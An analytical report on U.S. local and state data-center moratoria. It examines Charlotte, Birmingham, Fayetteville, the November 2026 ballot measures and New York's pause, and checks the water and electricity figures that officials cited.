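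At the public hearing on May 26, only five of the 36 speakers opposed a pause, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*. Some speakers brought up Fayetteville, Georgia. WFDD's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026) relayed the claim that a data center there had used 30 million gallons of water without paying and had lowered its neighbors' water pressure. The operator, QTS, had paid a year earlier, when the county billed it, and nobody has shown that its water use affected anyone's pressure. Fayette County had published its correction 13 days before the hearing. The claim had spread from a letter posted on Facebook in Georgia to testimony in Charlotte in about four weeks, without the correction.

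Government Technology reported that a power engineer defended a moratorium in Madison, Wisconsin, by citing a projected 25 percent rise in Virginians' electric bills by 2030. The middle estimate in that forecast is 7 percent.

North Carolina law requires a council to give its reasons for a moratorium, the alternatives it considered, an end date and a schedule of work. In slides for a committee meeting on June 1, the City of Charlotte (2026) gave "environmental impacts, energy consumption, and water usage" as concerns and attached no quantity to any of them. Neither the staff's plausible number nor the speakers' misleading one became part of the stated reasons. The law demands factual evidence only if a council wants to stop a project that would otherwise be exempt, such as one with a building permit or an approved rezoning. The slides also listed the projects under way:

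| Project | Expected capacity | Under the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse | 300–500 MW | Exempt |
| Digital Realty, Moore's Chapel | 400 MW | Exempt |
| Digital Realty, Uptown | 12 MW | Exempt |
| American Tower | Up to 3 MW | Paused |

The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026) reported that the council voted unanimously on June 8 for a 150-day moratorium. The moratorium stopped 3 MW out of more than 700 MW. The figure of 1.2 million gallons was for a site that could still go ahead. Nearly 6,000 people had signed a petition against the American Tower project, the smallest of the four. One argument against the moratorium was that people were applying claims about hyperscale sites to every data center, and it had some merit in this case.

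In October the council extended the moratorium to October 18, 2027, at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It already had a report on local impacts from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. A council could use a moratorium to get better figures than those presented at the hearing, but only for later projects.

### The numbers in moratorium texts

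Some moratoria do include figures. In March 2025 the commissioners of Kootenai County, Idaho, halted applications for 182 days after developers showed interest in land above the Rathdrum Prairie Aquifer. It belongs to a larger aquifer that is the only source of drinking water for more than 600,000 people. In Kootenai County's *Emergency Moratorium* (2025), the commissioners listed what data centers "typically" do:

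- They draw 500,000 to 5 million gallons of water a day.
- They produce about as much wastewater as the water they draw.
- They draw up to "100 megawatts of electricity per year".

Five million gallons a day is far from typical. Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, the company's largest water user in the United States, took in roughly 3.5 million gallons a day in 2024. Five million is also too high for a 100 MW site. Each liter of water that evaporates carries away about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the site's heat by evaporation takes about 950,000 gallons a day. Including the water that operators drain from the cooling towers, the site would need about 1.3 million gallons a day.

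The second item contradicts the worry behind the resolution, because a site that returned all its water would consume none and pose much less risk to the aquifer's volume. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers consume about 75 percent of the water they take from utilities, which would leave about a quarter as wastewater. By that estimate, the commissioners overstated the wastewater by a factor of about four.

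The electricity figure is wrongly given as "per year", since a megawatt is already a rate. It also understates the demand of many AI campuses, which are several times larger than 100 MW. The commissioners could have justified the pause without any of these numbers, because the county depends on the aquifer and needed time to decide where data centers could go and what permits they would need.

Savannah, Georgia, set a much lower threshold of 10 MW. The City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) went before the council on August 27 and covers data centers of that size or larger. City lawyers wrote that such sites often need "millions of gallons of water daily". By the arithmetic used for Kootenai County, a 10 MW site at full capacity would use about 130,000 gallons a day, and a site would need to be nearly 160 MW to use 2 million. The lawyers' description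 fits a hyperscale site with cooling towers, but the ordinance would also stop much smaller sites.

The City of Savannah also wrote that capacity assessments and utility reports supported its findings, but it quoted no figures from them. A later section orders a study of whether the water system can support large data centers. Officials normally do that study during a moratorium, so it is reasonable for the city not to have the answer yet, but this means the "millions of gallons" probably came from general coverage of data centers rather than from Savannah's own utility.

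Commissioners in Sarasota County, Florida, got better numbers from a staff presentation. Staff told them that a data center of about 100,000 square feet can use 52,000 gallons of water a day and that larger ones use 500,000 to 2 million, according to Sarasota News Leader's *12-month freeze on any acceptance or approval of data center applications* (2026). Google's sites in The Dalles, Oregon, averaged 1.5 million gallons a day in 2025, so the upper range fits a large complex that cools by evaporation, but it would greatly overstate the use of a site with dry coolers. One commissioner called the water use "a huge red flag", and the commission froze applications for a year.

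### Birmingham's pause and the project it spared

A moratorium does not always stop the data center that residents are fighting. In Birmingham, Alabama, it did not stop a multibillion-dollar project by the AI cloud company Nebius in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood.

City staff proposed a 180-day pause at a hearing on January 13, 2026. They said projects that had already submitted permit materials would be exempt, according to Citizen Portal's meeting summary, *Council refers proposed temporary suspension on data centers to Planning & Zoning*. Nebius applied for its building permit on January 29, according to Yellowhammer News' *Permit filed for multibillion-dollar, 75-acre data center in Birmingham* (2026). The council passed the pause unanimously on March 3.

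Any developer who followed the January hearing had seven weeks to file and escape the pause. A city that announces such an exemption in advance gives developers a reason to hurry. That doesn't show that Nebius rushed, since plans for a project of this size take longer than two weeks to prepare.

The pause covers new or expanding sites of 20 MW or more. Bowser reported in The Birmingham Times that it exempted developments with "completed permits", including Nebius's project and an expansion by the operator DC BLOX. That wording probably makes the Nebius project sound further along than it was, since Yellowhammer News described its permit as still under review. *Alabama Moratoria* (2026), part of Bommarito's inventory, describes the exempt projects' applications or permits as complete or under review.

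WBHM (2026) reported that more than a hundred residents came to a March 26 zoning board meeting with questions about the Nebius site, including how much noise it would make, and that many of the questions went unanswered. The council adopted permanent rules in June, but Government Technology reported that they don't apply to Nebius either, unless it expands its plans. When Independence, Missouri, paused new applications, it also exempted a Nebius project already under review.

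### Which came first

The order of events can rule out some explanations for a restriction. Fayetteville's council adopted its ban before most people had heard of QTS's unbilled water, although the two are sometimes mentioned together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2022 | The council votes 5–0 to annex and rezone land for data centers, over the objections of up to two dozen speakers |
| January 27, 2026 | About 100 residents attend as the planning commission rejects a second developer's plan |
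| By mid-February | The city pauses new applications but exempts that plan |
| March | The developer withdraws its appeal to the council |
| April | The council bans new data centers in every zoning district |
| Around the end of April | James Clifton posts the utility's letter to QTS on Facebook |
| May 7 | E&E News publishes the first national story |

Skibell wrote on May 7 that the council had voted "last month" and that the letter had come out "last week". Georgia requires public notice before a zoning change, so officials must have been preparing the ban before Clifton posted the letter, and the national story can't have caused it.

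The local explanation is more convincing. The Citizen's *It’s a data center for the center of Fayette* (2022) described people crying as they asked the council not to put data centers beside their neighborhoods. They lost, and the QTS campus grew. In The Citizen's *Fayetteville Planning Commission Denies Data Center* (2026), resident Jesse Brooks said every public comment at the January 2026 meeting opposed a second developer's plan. Brooks later said the city had approved QTS too quickly and lost people's trust.

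The January decision was only advisory because the zoning already allowed a data center on the land. Experts told The Citizen that a refusal by the council would probably lead to a lawsuit (*Data Center Denial Heads to Fayetteville City Council on Appeal*). The developer, Crow Holdings, withdrew its application anyway (Oladimeji, 2026, *Developer Withdraws Fayetteville, Georgia Data Center Application*). By then, The Citizen's story about the January meeting had drawn more than 12,000 views. Local news may have helped keep up the pressure, but residents had started the dispute.

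In April 2026, news reports said that four companies had approached Seattle's power company about building five large data centers. The city council then received thousands of emails, according to Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*. By June 9, it had passed an emergency moratorium. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) put the five sites' maximum demand at 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes.

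That conversion allows 1.23 kilowatts per home, a fair yearly average. But it assumes that the companies build all five sites and run them at full power, and they had only made inquiries. Still, the basic facts in the news reports were right, and residents had good reason to write.

### When counties act

Individual cases can't show how often news comes before a restriction. Miklian's study, published in November 2026, is the widest attempt to measure this. He collected records of data center projects from four public sources: Server Country, Compute Atlas, Environmental Protection Agency permit and facility records, and the research institute Epoch AI. He merged duplicate records, which left 2,191 projects, and used their addresses to place 2,156 of them in 703 counties.

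The restrictions come from Bommarito's inventory of moratoria. By April 2026, Bommarito had identified 222 moratoria of all kinds from about 4,400 documents, and the inventory has grown much larger since. Miklian kept the records that had a usable date and mentioned data centers, then removed 14 measures that were still pending. He matched the remaining 603 restrictions, in 445 counties, to projects by county and month.

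This matching is imprecise because a county counts as having a restriction if any city, township or village in it adopted one. Fayetteville's ban, for instance, has no force outside the city. The inventory's compilers also flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking. An April version listed Birmingham's pause as "Pending" in one place and counted it as in force in another. Miklian used a later version, which may have fixed this.

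Of the 445 counties, 256 had no recorded project when they first acted. Some were probably preparing for future proposals. Others may have acted on inquiries that no inventory recorded, as Kootenai County did when its staff heard from interested developers. Still, 27 percent of counties with a recorded project restricted data centers, compared with 10 percent of counties without one.

Miklian compared 274 counties where he knew the month of the first announcement with 2,507 counties that had no project. Counties adopted their first restriction in about 1 of every 1,000 county-months. In the six months beginning with an announcement, the monthly rate of first restrictions was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties without a project. It was 0.38 points higher in the next six months and 0.49 points higher after that.

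In those first six months, 33 counties adopted a first restriction, followed by nine in the next six months and 12 in the year after that. The drop has several possible causes. A moratorium can do little about a project that already has permits. The counties most willing to act leave the sample when they adopt a restriction, so those that remain are more permissive. Many projects were also announced in 2026, too recently for a full year of follow-up, which lowers the later counts but should affect the rates much less.

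Even in the busiest period, only 33 of the 274 counties with a new project (12 percent) restricted anything in the first six months.

Timing affects the accuracy of the numbers because nobody has a meter reading in the first six months after an announcement. Officials have only the developer's projection, figures from other places and what residents have read. In Yorkville, Illinois, the developers cut their projection by more than 90 percent after changing the design.

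### Does local coverage lead to restrictions?

Miklian searched for local or regional news about the first project in each of 191 counties. Journalists had reported on the project by the month it was announced in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer. In 15 counties, journalists reported when officials would next meet or vote, typically about 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties.

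This is fair evidence that people with more local news can find out about a project sooner, but it doesn't prove that the outlets are the reason. Counties with several outlets tend to have more people, and a project near a city attracts attention in other ways.

Coverage made no visible difference to whether local governments then adopted restrictions. For five months after the announcement month, Miklian tracked counties that hadn't yet acted. Eleven of the 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of the 82 without it.

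The study included too few counties to rule out a real effect. By a simple calculation, the share of counties that acted could be anywhere from about 9 points lower with coverage to about 11 points higher. Only 12 percent of counties without coverage acted, so coverage could have nearly doubled the rate and the study might still have missed it.

Counties with coverage did have more recorded protest. By the announcement month, Miklian's sources had recorded citizen action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and 9 of the 96 without. Part of that gap probably arises because researchers compile protest databases largely from news reports, so they are more likely to miss a protest in a county with no newspaper.

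Miklian's figures support the claim that coverage helps residents take part, but not his broader conclusion that they are more likely to succeed where "the local media environment is rich and responsive". Elsewhere in the paper, he writes more narrowly that early reporting gives residents a chance to participate "whichever policy they favored".

News of one county's restrictions can also reach other counties, but Miklian found no clear increase in restrictions across all counties that shared a news website with a recent adopter. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new applications, and seven weeks later the city council in Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause. But Waterloo residents had pushed for it after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which would be reason enough without the news from Linn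 County.

The study also doesn't examine the content of the stories, so an article with a meter reading counts the same as one with the wrong unit. It also leaves out national news and social media. So it can't show whether inaccurate figures produce more restrictions than accurate ones. Testing that would require checking the numbers in local stories published before each county's vote, then comparing counties with accurate and inaccurate reporting on similar projects.

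### The November 3 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and opponents won nearly all of them. The exact score depends on who counted:

| Count | Measures | States | Restrictive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miklian | 42 | 8 | 42 |
| Ballotpedia | 41 | Not given | 40 |
| CNBC | 41 | 10 | Not given |

CNBC's figures come from Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a newsletter from the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers, which probably explains why his list omits Harwood and why he reported no exceptions.

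Other trackers use different criteria. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also includes voter-approval requirements that their sponsors wrote to stop a data center, even if the requirements are general rules.

Harwood's voters turned down an extra layer of review, and a person could do that without wanting a data center. The vote was therefore a weaker win for the industry than it sounded in a Bloomberg headline, quoted by Political Wire, that only one town had "voted in favor of data centers".

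The remaining difference in the totals seems to be two approvals. Miklian counted 29 restrictions that voters approved and 13 proposals to allow or support development that they rejected. Bonatesta reported 27 approvals, which leaves 13 rejections among Ballotpedia's 40 restrictive results. Miklian's list also covers two fewer states than CNBC's, so the two lists must include some different places.

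Reports also label bans differently. Bonatesta counted three full bans in Ohio, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, listed five Ohio towns that approved "outright bans": Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Four others, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned only sites above 25 MW. Reporters should check for a size limit before writing that a town "banned data centers."

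Miklian found that the restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent. Of the 38 places he could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. The restrictive side won 79.7 percent in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent.

The median is a little above the highest national poll result, which was 75 percent opposed to a data center near their home. But these places aren't representative of the country, because a question usually reaches the ballot where people already care about it. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory, so officials don't have to follow the results.

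Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The evidence for the worry about bills was stronger in some states than in others. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois seven, and both states are at least partly in the PJM region, where data centers have measurably raised capacity charges. In most other states the effect on bills has been far smaller. The counts don't record what voters had read, so they can't show how many were responding to an accurate figure.

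Some of the votes repeated a council's earlier decision. Urbana, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in a light manufacturing district, and a developer proposed a data center. After months of protest, the council unanimously reversed the change in June 2026, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change*. Voters approved a ban five months later.

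In January 2027, residents of Coweta County, Georgia, next to Fayette County, will vote on whether to overturn the rezoning that approved a data center called Project Sail and whether to ban new data centers throughout the county (White-Stevens, 2026, *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*). Most moratoria spare projects that already have approval, but this vote could revoke Project Sail's. If it does, the developer may well argue in court that the earlier decision already gave it rights.

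## State laws and the numbers behind them

Towns can ban data centers only within their own borders, and they don't set regional electricity rates. States issue environmental permits, regulate utilities, grant tax breaks and decide how much control towns have over land. State legislators filed hundreds of bills on data centers in 2026. The best-known, in New York, began with a list of figures that only partly match the records.

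### What legislatures passed

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 data center bills in state legislatures in 2026. About 54 of them, or 11 percent, created or increased incentives for developers, down from 32 percent of the 308 bills he reviewed a year earlier. He put almost 90 percent of the newer bills in a broad category that includes any bill showing "a dampened enthusiasm" for data centers.

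Bernard states in the article that he tracks this legislation for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. His affiliation is a reason to treat the broad category with care, but the incentive count is easier to check. Although incentives' share of the bills fell from 32 to 11 percent, legislators may have proposed about as many per year as before, while introducing many more bills of other kinds. The older set covered several years and the newer one roughly a single round of sessions.

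By the end of July, 47 of the measures, about one in ten, had become law or passed as resolutions. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centers, 12 called for data collection or a study, and nine cut existing incentives. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025.

| Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties | A New Jersey bill would require an impact statement before a developer applies to a town |
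| Rate protection | Oregon requires a separate electricity rate for data centers |
| Ended tax breaks | Illinois's governor paused new incentives |
| Pauses | New York's order of July 2026 |
| Limits on local power | West Virginia exempts certified sites from local zoning and noise rules |

The New Jersey proposal addresses a problem officials faced in Charlotte, where they had few figures for the projects at hand when they weighed a moratorium. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S4402*, the developer of a very large data center would send the State Planning Commission a statement of the project's likely effects. The commission would pass it to the utility regulator, the environmental department and the town before the town received an application. The statement's figures would still be projections, which can change as much as they did in Yorkville, Illinois, but state engineers could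 question them before the public hearing.

Some newer bills would restrict nondisclosure agreements between developers and officials, and others would make developers put up money to clear the site in case they abandon it.

State laws can stop local governments from restricting data centers or from approving them. In West Virginia, a county can't apply its noise limit to a certified data center. Other states have considered bills that would give towns more zoning power or supply them with model ordinances. New York's original bill would have stopped towns from issuing permits, even for a data center they wanted.

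### New York's bill and the governor's order

That February bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), would have blocked all state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until 90 days after the state finished new regulations. The state could not have issued those regulations for at least three years. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) argued that the bill would effectively kill every data center proposal in the state.

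Lawmakers settled on a shorter pause. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Both houses passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the votes as 102–39 in the Assembly and 44–16 in the Senate, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43–17.

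Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill. On July 14 she issued Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide pause, which covers fewer sites than the bill would. According to Facilities Dive, a trade news site, she wanted time to review the bill.

| | February bill | Bill passed in June | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
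| Permits paused | All state and local | State environmental | Discretionary state environmental |
| Length | Over three years | One year | Until the impact study is final |
| Study deadline | None; at least 18 months | 18 months | None in the text |
| Status | Replaced | Awaiting the governor | In force |

The bill that passed exempts permit renewals and projects already under construction. The order exempts projects whose applications the state had already judged complete, along with data centers that support manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It counts neighboring buildings as one site, so a developer can't avoid the order by splitting a campus into 40 MW pieces. CNHI, a newspaper company, quoted an official who supported the order but pointed out that several proposed sites would use less than 50 MW.

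Under the bill, permits could resume after 12 months, but the state has 18 months to finish its report, so officials might have to decide on projects six months before they had the evidence. The order avoids that gap by keeping the pause in place until the study is done. But *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Phillips Lytle, found that the order's text sets no deadline, although the governor's press release promised a pause of up to one year. An open-ended pause is easier to challenge in court as a ban.

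The bill was still on its way to the governor on December 2, when supporters rallied for her to sign it, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. She often leaves contested bills until late in the year, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, from the law firm Hodgson Russ, predicted a veto. If she signs in December, the bill's one-year pause will last until December 2027, about five months after the one-year pause she announced in July ends.

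### What the state has to measure

Under the order, the Department of Public Service must study data centers' energy demand, water use, air pollution and noise, and their effects on water quality and disadvantaged communities. The Department of Environmental Conservation has 12 months to report on whether its water withdrawal rules suit such large users.

The version of the bill that the New York State Assembly passed has a far more exact list, which includes average and peak electric load. It separates water withdrawn, discharged and consumed, which would prevent the mix-up between "using" and "consuming" in stories about The Dalles, Oregon. The list also includes noise levels at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements of this kind for any named hyperscale site in the country, so New York's would be among the first.

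The list includes a daily rate of water consumption but not peak-day demand. The report section also assigns the work to a state agency without requiring operators to hand over their meter readings. Cornell engineer Fengqi You told Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, that "data and transparency" would be the hardest part. Detailed figures for individual sites are often missing or inconsistent.

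New York is starting with little information about data centers. Cullen and Dykman's *New York Becomes the First State to Impose a Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order lets the environmental department ask applicants whether their project is a data center. Agencies evidently couldn't always tell from the application.

Besides the study, the bill would require developers to hold a hearing in the host community at least three months before they receive a state permit, and to give residents 30 days' notice that includes projected energy and water use and any public subsidies.

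The bill also encourages "closed-loop" cooling, which it defines as recirculating coolant with "minimal fresh water intake". Many companies' statements don't define the term. The bill's definition would exclude most sites that evaporate a lot of water outdoors, but it gives no number for "minimal", so developers and regulators would have to argue about what counts project by project.

### Figures in the February bill

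The February bill opened with findings, the statements of fact that explain why legislators think a law is needed. The findings include figures on electricity and water but none on noise. Only one of the figures has a named source, Bloomberg.

| Finding | Compared with other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9,000 MW of new demand, about double household use | 1.2 to 1.5 times household use | Too high |
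| Tripled data centers would use more electricity than 28 million homes | About 53 million homes | Far too low |
| Tripled data centers would need the water of 18.5 million homes for cooling | Five to nine times a projection for 2030 | Far too high |
| Household rates rose 13% in 2025, mostly because of data centers | 7.1%, with data centers a minor national cause | Too high, wrong cause |
| 70% of places with year-on-year price rises were near data centers | Bloomberg compared 2020 with 2025 | Wrong period |

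The water figure probably came from Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes data centers. *New York's Data Center Crisis* (2026), a fact sheet from the group, estimates that cooling AI servers could take "as many as 720 billion gallons" a year by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. It appeared in April, two months after the bill, so lawmakers may have used earlier material from the group or drawn on the same source. The group campaigned for the bill, and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's sponsors, later said she was proud to have worked with the group on the version that passed.

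The group's fact sheet gave the figure as an upper limit, but the bill said a tripling of data centers "would require" that amount. The bill also dropped the words "indoor needs" and applied the figure to all servers, not just AI servers.

The upper limit is hard to believe because it is nearly twice the on-site consumption in Masanet's deliberately extreme high case for 2030. Han and colleagues project that all US data centers will take in 81 to 147 billion gallons in 2030 if they use water at the 2024 rate.

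The endnotes, which cite the Riverside paper on AI's water use and a 2024 government report on data center electricity, point to where the excess came from. The 28 million homes in the bill's electricity finding use about 302 TWh a year at 900 kilowatt-hours a month each. If the group based its water estimate on a similar amount of electricity, it assumed about 9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Researchers have measured monthly peaks at about that level in Arizona, but large operators average about 0.6 liters over a year.

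The electricity finding, by contrast, understates the growth. LBNL estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, so triple that would be 576 TWh, as much as about 53 million homes use. The finding's "more than 28 million" is literally true but only about half that number. The legislators may have paired a figure for AI servers with a forecast for all data centers.

The 13 percent figure for bills is nearly twice the 7.1 percent rise in residential prices that Consumer Reports gave for 2025. The higher figure may compare January with a later month, when rates are usually higher. Either way, data centers can't have caused most of the increase nationally. Kay and colleagues' national estimate of their effect on wholesale prices works out to an increase of roughly 0.6 to 3 percent in a typical bill. The estimate leaves out capacity charges and new power lines, but outside the mid-Atlantic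 those are unlikely to make up the difference.

New York had better local evidence that large computing sites can raise electricity bills, but the legislation's findings didn't include it. Food & Water Watch cites a study in which cryptocurrency mining cost upstate households $204 million a year in higher electricity bills. State regulators have described how this can happen in some upstate towns that get a fixed allocation of cheap hydropower. When a mine uses up the allocation, the town buys more expensive power and spreads the expense over everyone.

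S&P Global soon quoted one of the bill's findings, that 56 percent of data centers' electricity comes from fossil fuels. It attributed the figure to the legislation, but readers could easily assume that legislators had checked it.

### A queue presented as a forecast

For electricity demand, lawmakers did rely on utility data. The 9,000 MW figure came from requests in the queue of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid. The February bill called the figure a projection. In June, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported 28 large data centers in the queue and estimated that they would add 9,682 MW to the grid.

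Six days after the February bill, the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) warned that requests in the queue might be "speculative or duplicative". The regulators put the total for all large projects in the queue at 11.9 GW, of which more than 8.3 GW had arrived in 2025.

The governor's order may have applied this total to data centers alone. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the order describes nearly 12 GW of data center demand in the queue as of May, more than 8 GW of it from 2025. These figures nearly match the regulators' February numbers, which covered "large load projects" and weren't limited to data centers. Gonzalez's count for data centers alone was about 2.2 GW lower. The difference could come from factories and other large users, or from data centers in the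 queue that her list didn't include.

The comparison with households changed as the queue grew:

- Food & Water Watch's fact sheet put 9,000 MW at about 1.5 times the electricity that New York's households use, which implies that households draw about 6,000 MW on average.
- NYPIRG's *Will Governor Hochul Hit the Pause Button on Data Centers*, by a New York consumer and environmental group, also gave 1.5 times, but for more than 11,000 MW. It may have paired the older ratio with a newer total.
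- In August, Assemblymember Anna Kelles, a sponsor, wrote in a New York State Assembly (2026) newsletter that more than 12 GW was "almost double" household use.
- A July letter to Hochul from about 100 groups, which Food & Water Watch (2026) published, called it "double".

If households use 6,000 MW, a 12,000 MW queue is twice household use, so the multiple that Kelles and the July letter gave is about right. The February bill gave the same multiple for 9,000 MW, which is 1.5 times household use, so its figure was about a third too high.

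All of these comparisons assume that developers build every site and run it at full power. Texas data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew about half the power they had requested. If New York built its whole queue and the sites also drew half of what they requested, the new demand would be about 6,000 MW, roughly equal to household use. If the queue instead shrank to less than a fifth of its size, as AEP Ohio's has, the signed contracts would total about 2,200 MW. Even 2,200 MW would be a large addition, and a bill could have cited that figure without exaggerating.

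Officials in other states have relied more directly on utility records. The Virginia legislature's audit commission used a study of utilities' costs, and New Jersey's investigators used PJM's auction prices. They reached different conclusions about household bills, partly because they studied different charges. That disagreement is more useful to legislators than one over how many homes a megawatt supplies.

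### Bills that failed

Maine nearly became the first state to enact a pause. According to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026), its legislature passed an 18-month pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it would have applied to the project in Jay. Her objection concerned one development, so the veto is not much evidence for or against the figures behind the bill. Legislators in at least a dozen other states have proposed pauses.

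Illinois's water reporting bill, the POWER Act, stalled in the spring. Governor JB Pritzker then paused new tax incentives for data centers and proposed his own policy framework, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). A package of bills in Ohio had also stalled by mid-June.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would impose a national pause until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Unlike New York's pause, this one would not depend on data about water or electricity. Bernard found that state bills almost never mention the effects of AI itself, even though some local activists oppose data centers because of those effects.

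Most of the 43 data center bills he found in Congress would impose no new rules. Republicans there have mainly backed measures to make data centers pay their own grid costs, an approach the White House has endorsed in a voluntary pledge. The head of the EPA has rejected calls for national standards.

Federal regulators could narrow what states can do. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission asked for comments on a proposal to take authority over how large electricity users connect to high-voltage lines. In June 2026 it ordered New York's grid operator, NYISO, and the state's transmission owners to justify their procedures for these connections.

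### Pause first, or regulate meanwhile

The best argument for a pause is that a permit usually locks in the rules in force when it is issued, so a state that keeps issuing permits while it studies data centers may finish its new rules after the largest projects are exempt from them. More than two thirds of New York's queue arrived in a single year. Kelles argues that the state needs to understand the combined effects of these projects before it approves more. The groups behind the July letter add that towns can't be left to take on some of the world's richest companies alone.

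Opponents say a pause drives investment away. Justin Wilcox, who runs the business group Upstate United, wrote to Hochul opposing any moratorium. The loss depends on how soon the projects could have started. A year's delay in an environmental permit may matter little to a project that must wait years for a grid connection, but a developer ready to break ground could go elsewhere.

New York was also already regulating large power users without a pause on construction. In February the Public Service Commission opened a case on how these users should connect and what they should pay. It took public comments in the spring, planned a technical conference by the end of December and set a February 2027 deadline for a staff paper. In 2018 the commission had let upstate municipal utilities charge cryptocurrency mines and similar users special rates, which dealt with a documented cost without stopping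 construction.

To protect ratepayers, the bill would require utilities to create a separate rate class for large data centers, but they would have until June 2030 to put it fully into effect. If Hochul signs the bill in December, its pause on permits could end two and a half years before that deadline. Some utilities would have to act sooner, because the commission couldn't approve any later rate increase that lacked the new class.

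The bill also goes further than most special rates by requiring data centers to pay for any rise in market electricity prices that they cause. That would cover costs that an ordinary utility rate can't, but regulators would have to estimate each year what prices would have been without the data centers. Kay and colleagues' estimates for a single quarter varied by a factor of four.

A pause in one state gives limited protection from higher prices. Food & Water Watch's own fact sheet explains that demand outside New York affects prices inside it, so a data center that moves to a neighboring state could still add to New Yorkers' bills. It would not add to demand on the local water supply, though.

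A megawatt threshold is also a poor guide to water use. Under the order, a 40 MW site that cools by evaporation could proceed and use roughly 500,000 gallons on a hot day, while a 60 MW site with dry coolers would have to wait even if it used almost no water. Eric Sjöstedt, a researcher at Virginia Tech, warned Randolph against a "blanket solution" for sites that differ so much in location, power source and cooling.

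Southern Nevada's water authority backed a narrower rule, a moratorium on evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. The rule limits the use of scarce water without stopping data centers, but it increases electricity use on hot afternoons, so it could be a mistake in a state with plenty of water and a strained grid.

New York could find out what its operating data centers use without stopping construction. If it required their owners to report monthly water deliveries, peak-day use and metered load now, it could have the figures before either study is due. A pause would still help with projects close to getting permits, because the state could apply what it learned to them.

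## How much construction local opposition has stopped

News stories usually measure the effect of local opposition in dollars, and the most quoted totals come from Data Center Watch. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks of large data center projects. It first counted $64 billion of projects "blocked or delayed" over the two years to March 2025, then $156 billion for 2025 and about $130 billion for the first three months of 2026. These totals combine delayed projects with cancelled ones, and they measure what developers announced, which is often more than they would have built.

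### What "blocked or delayed" includes

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists all 16 projects behind the first total. A project counts as blocked if officials rejected it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review disrupted its schedule but the developer still wanted to build. The list has six blocked projects worth $18 billion and ten delayed ones worth $46 billion.

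More than a third of the $64 billion comes from one delayed campus, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. Elected officials had already approved at least three of the other delayed projects when the list came out. One of these, in Santa Clara, California, was delayed by five months. The list values it at $79 million, which is what the developer paid for the property, so the dollar figures don't all measure the same thing.

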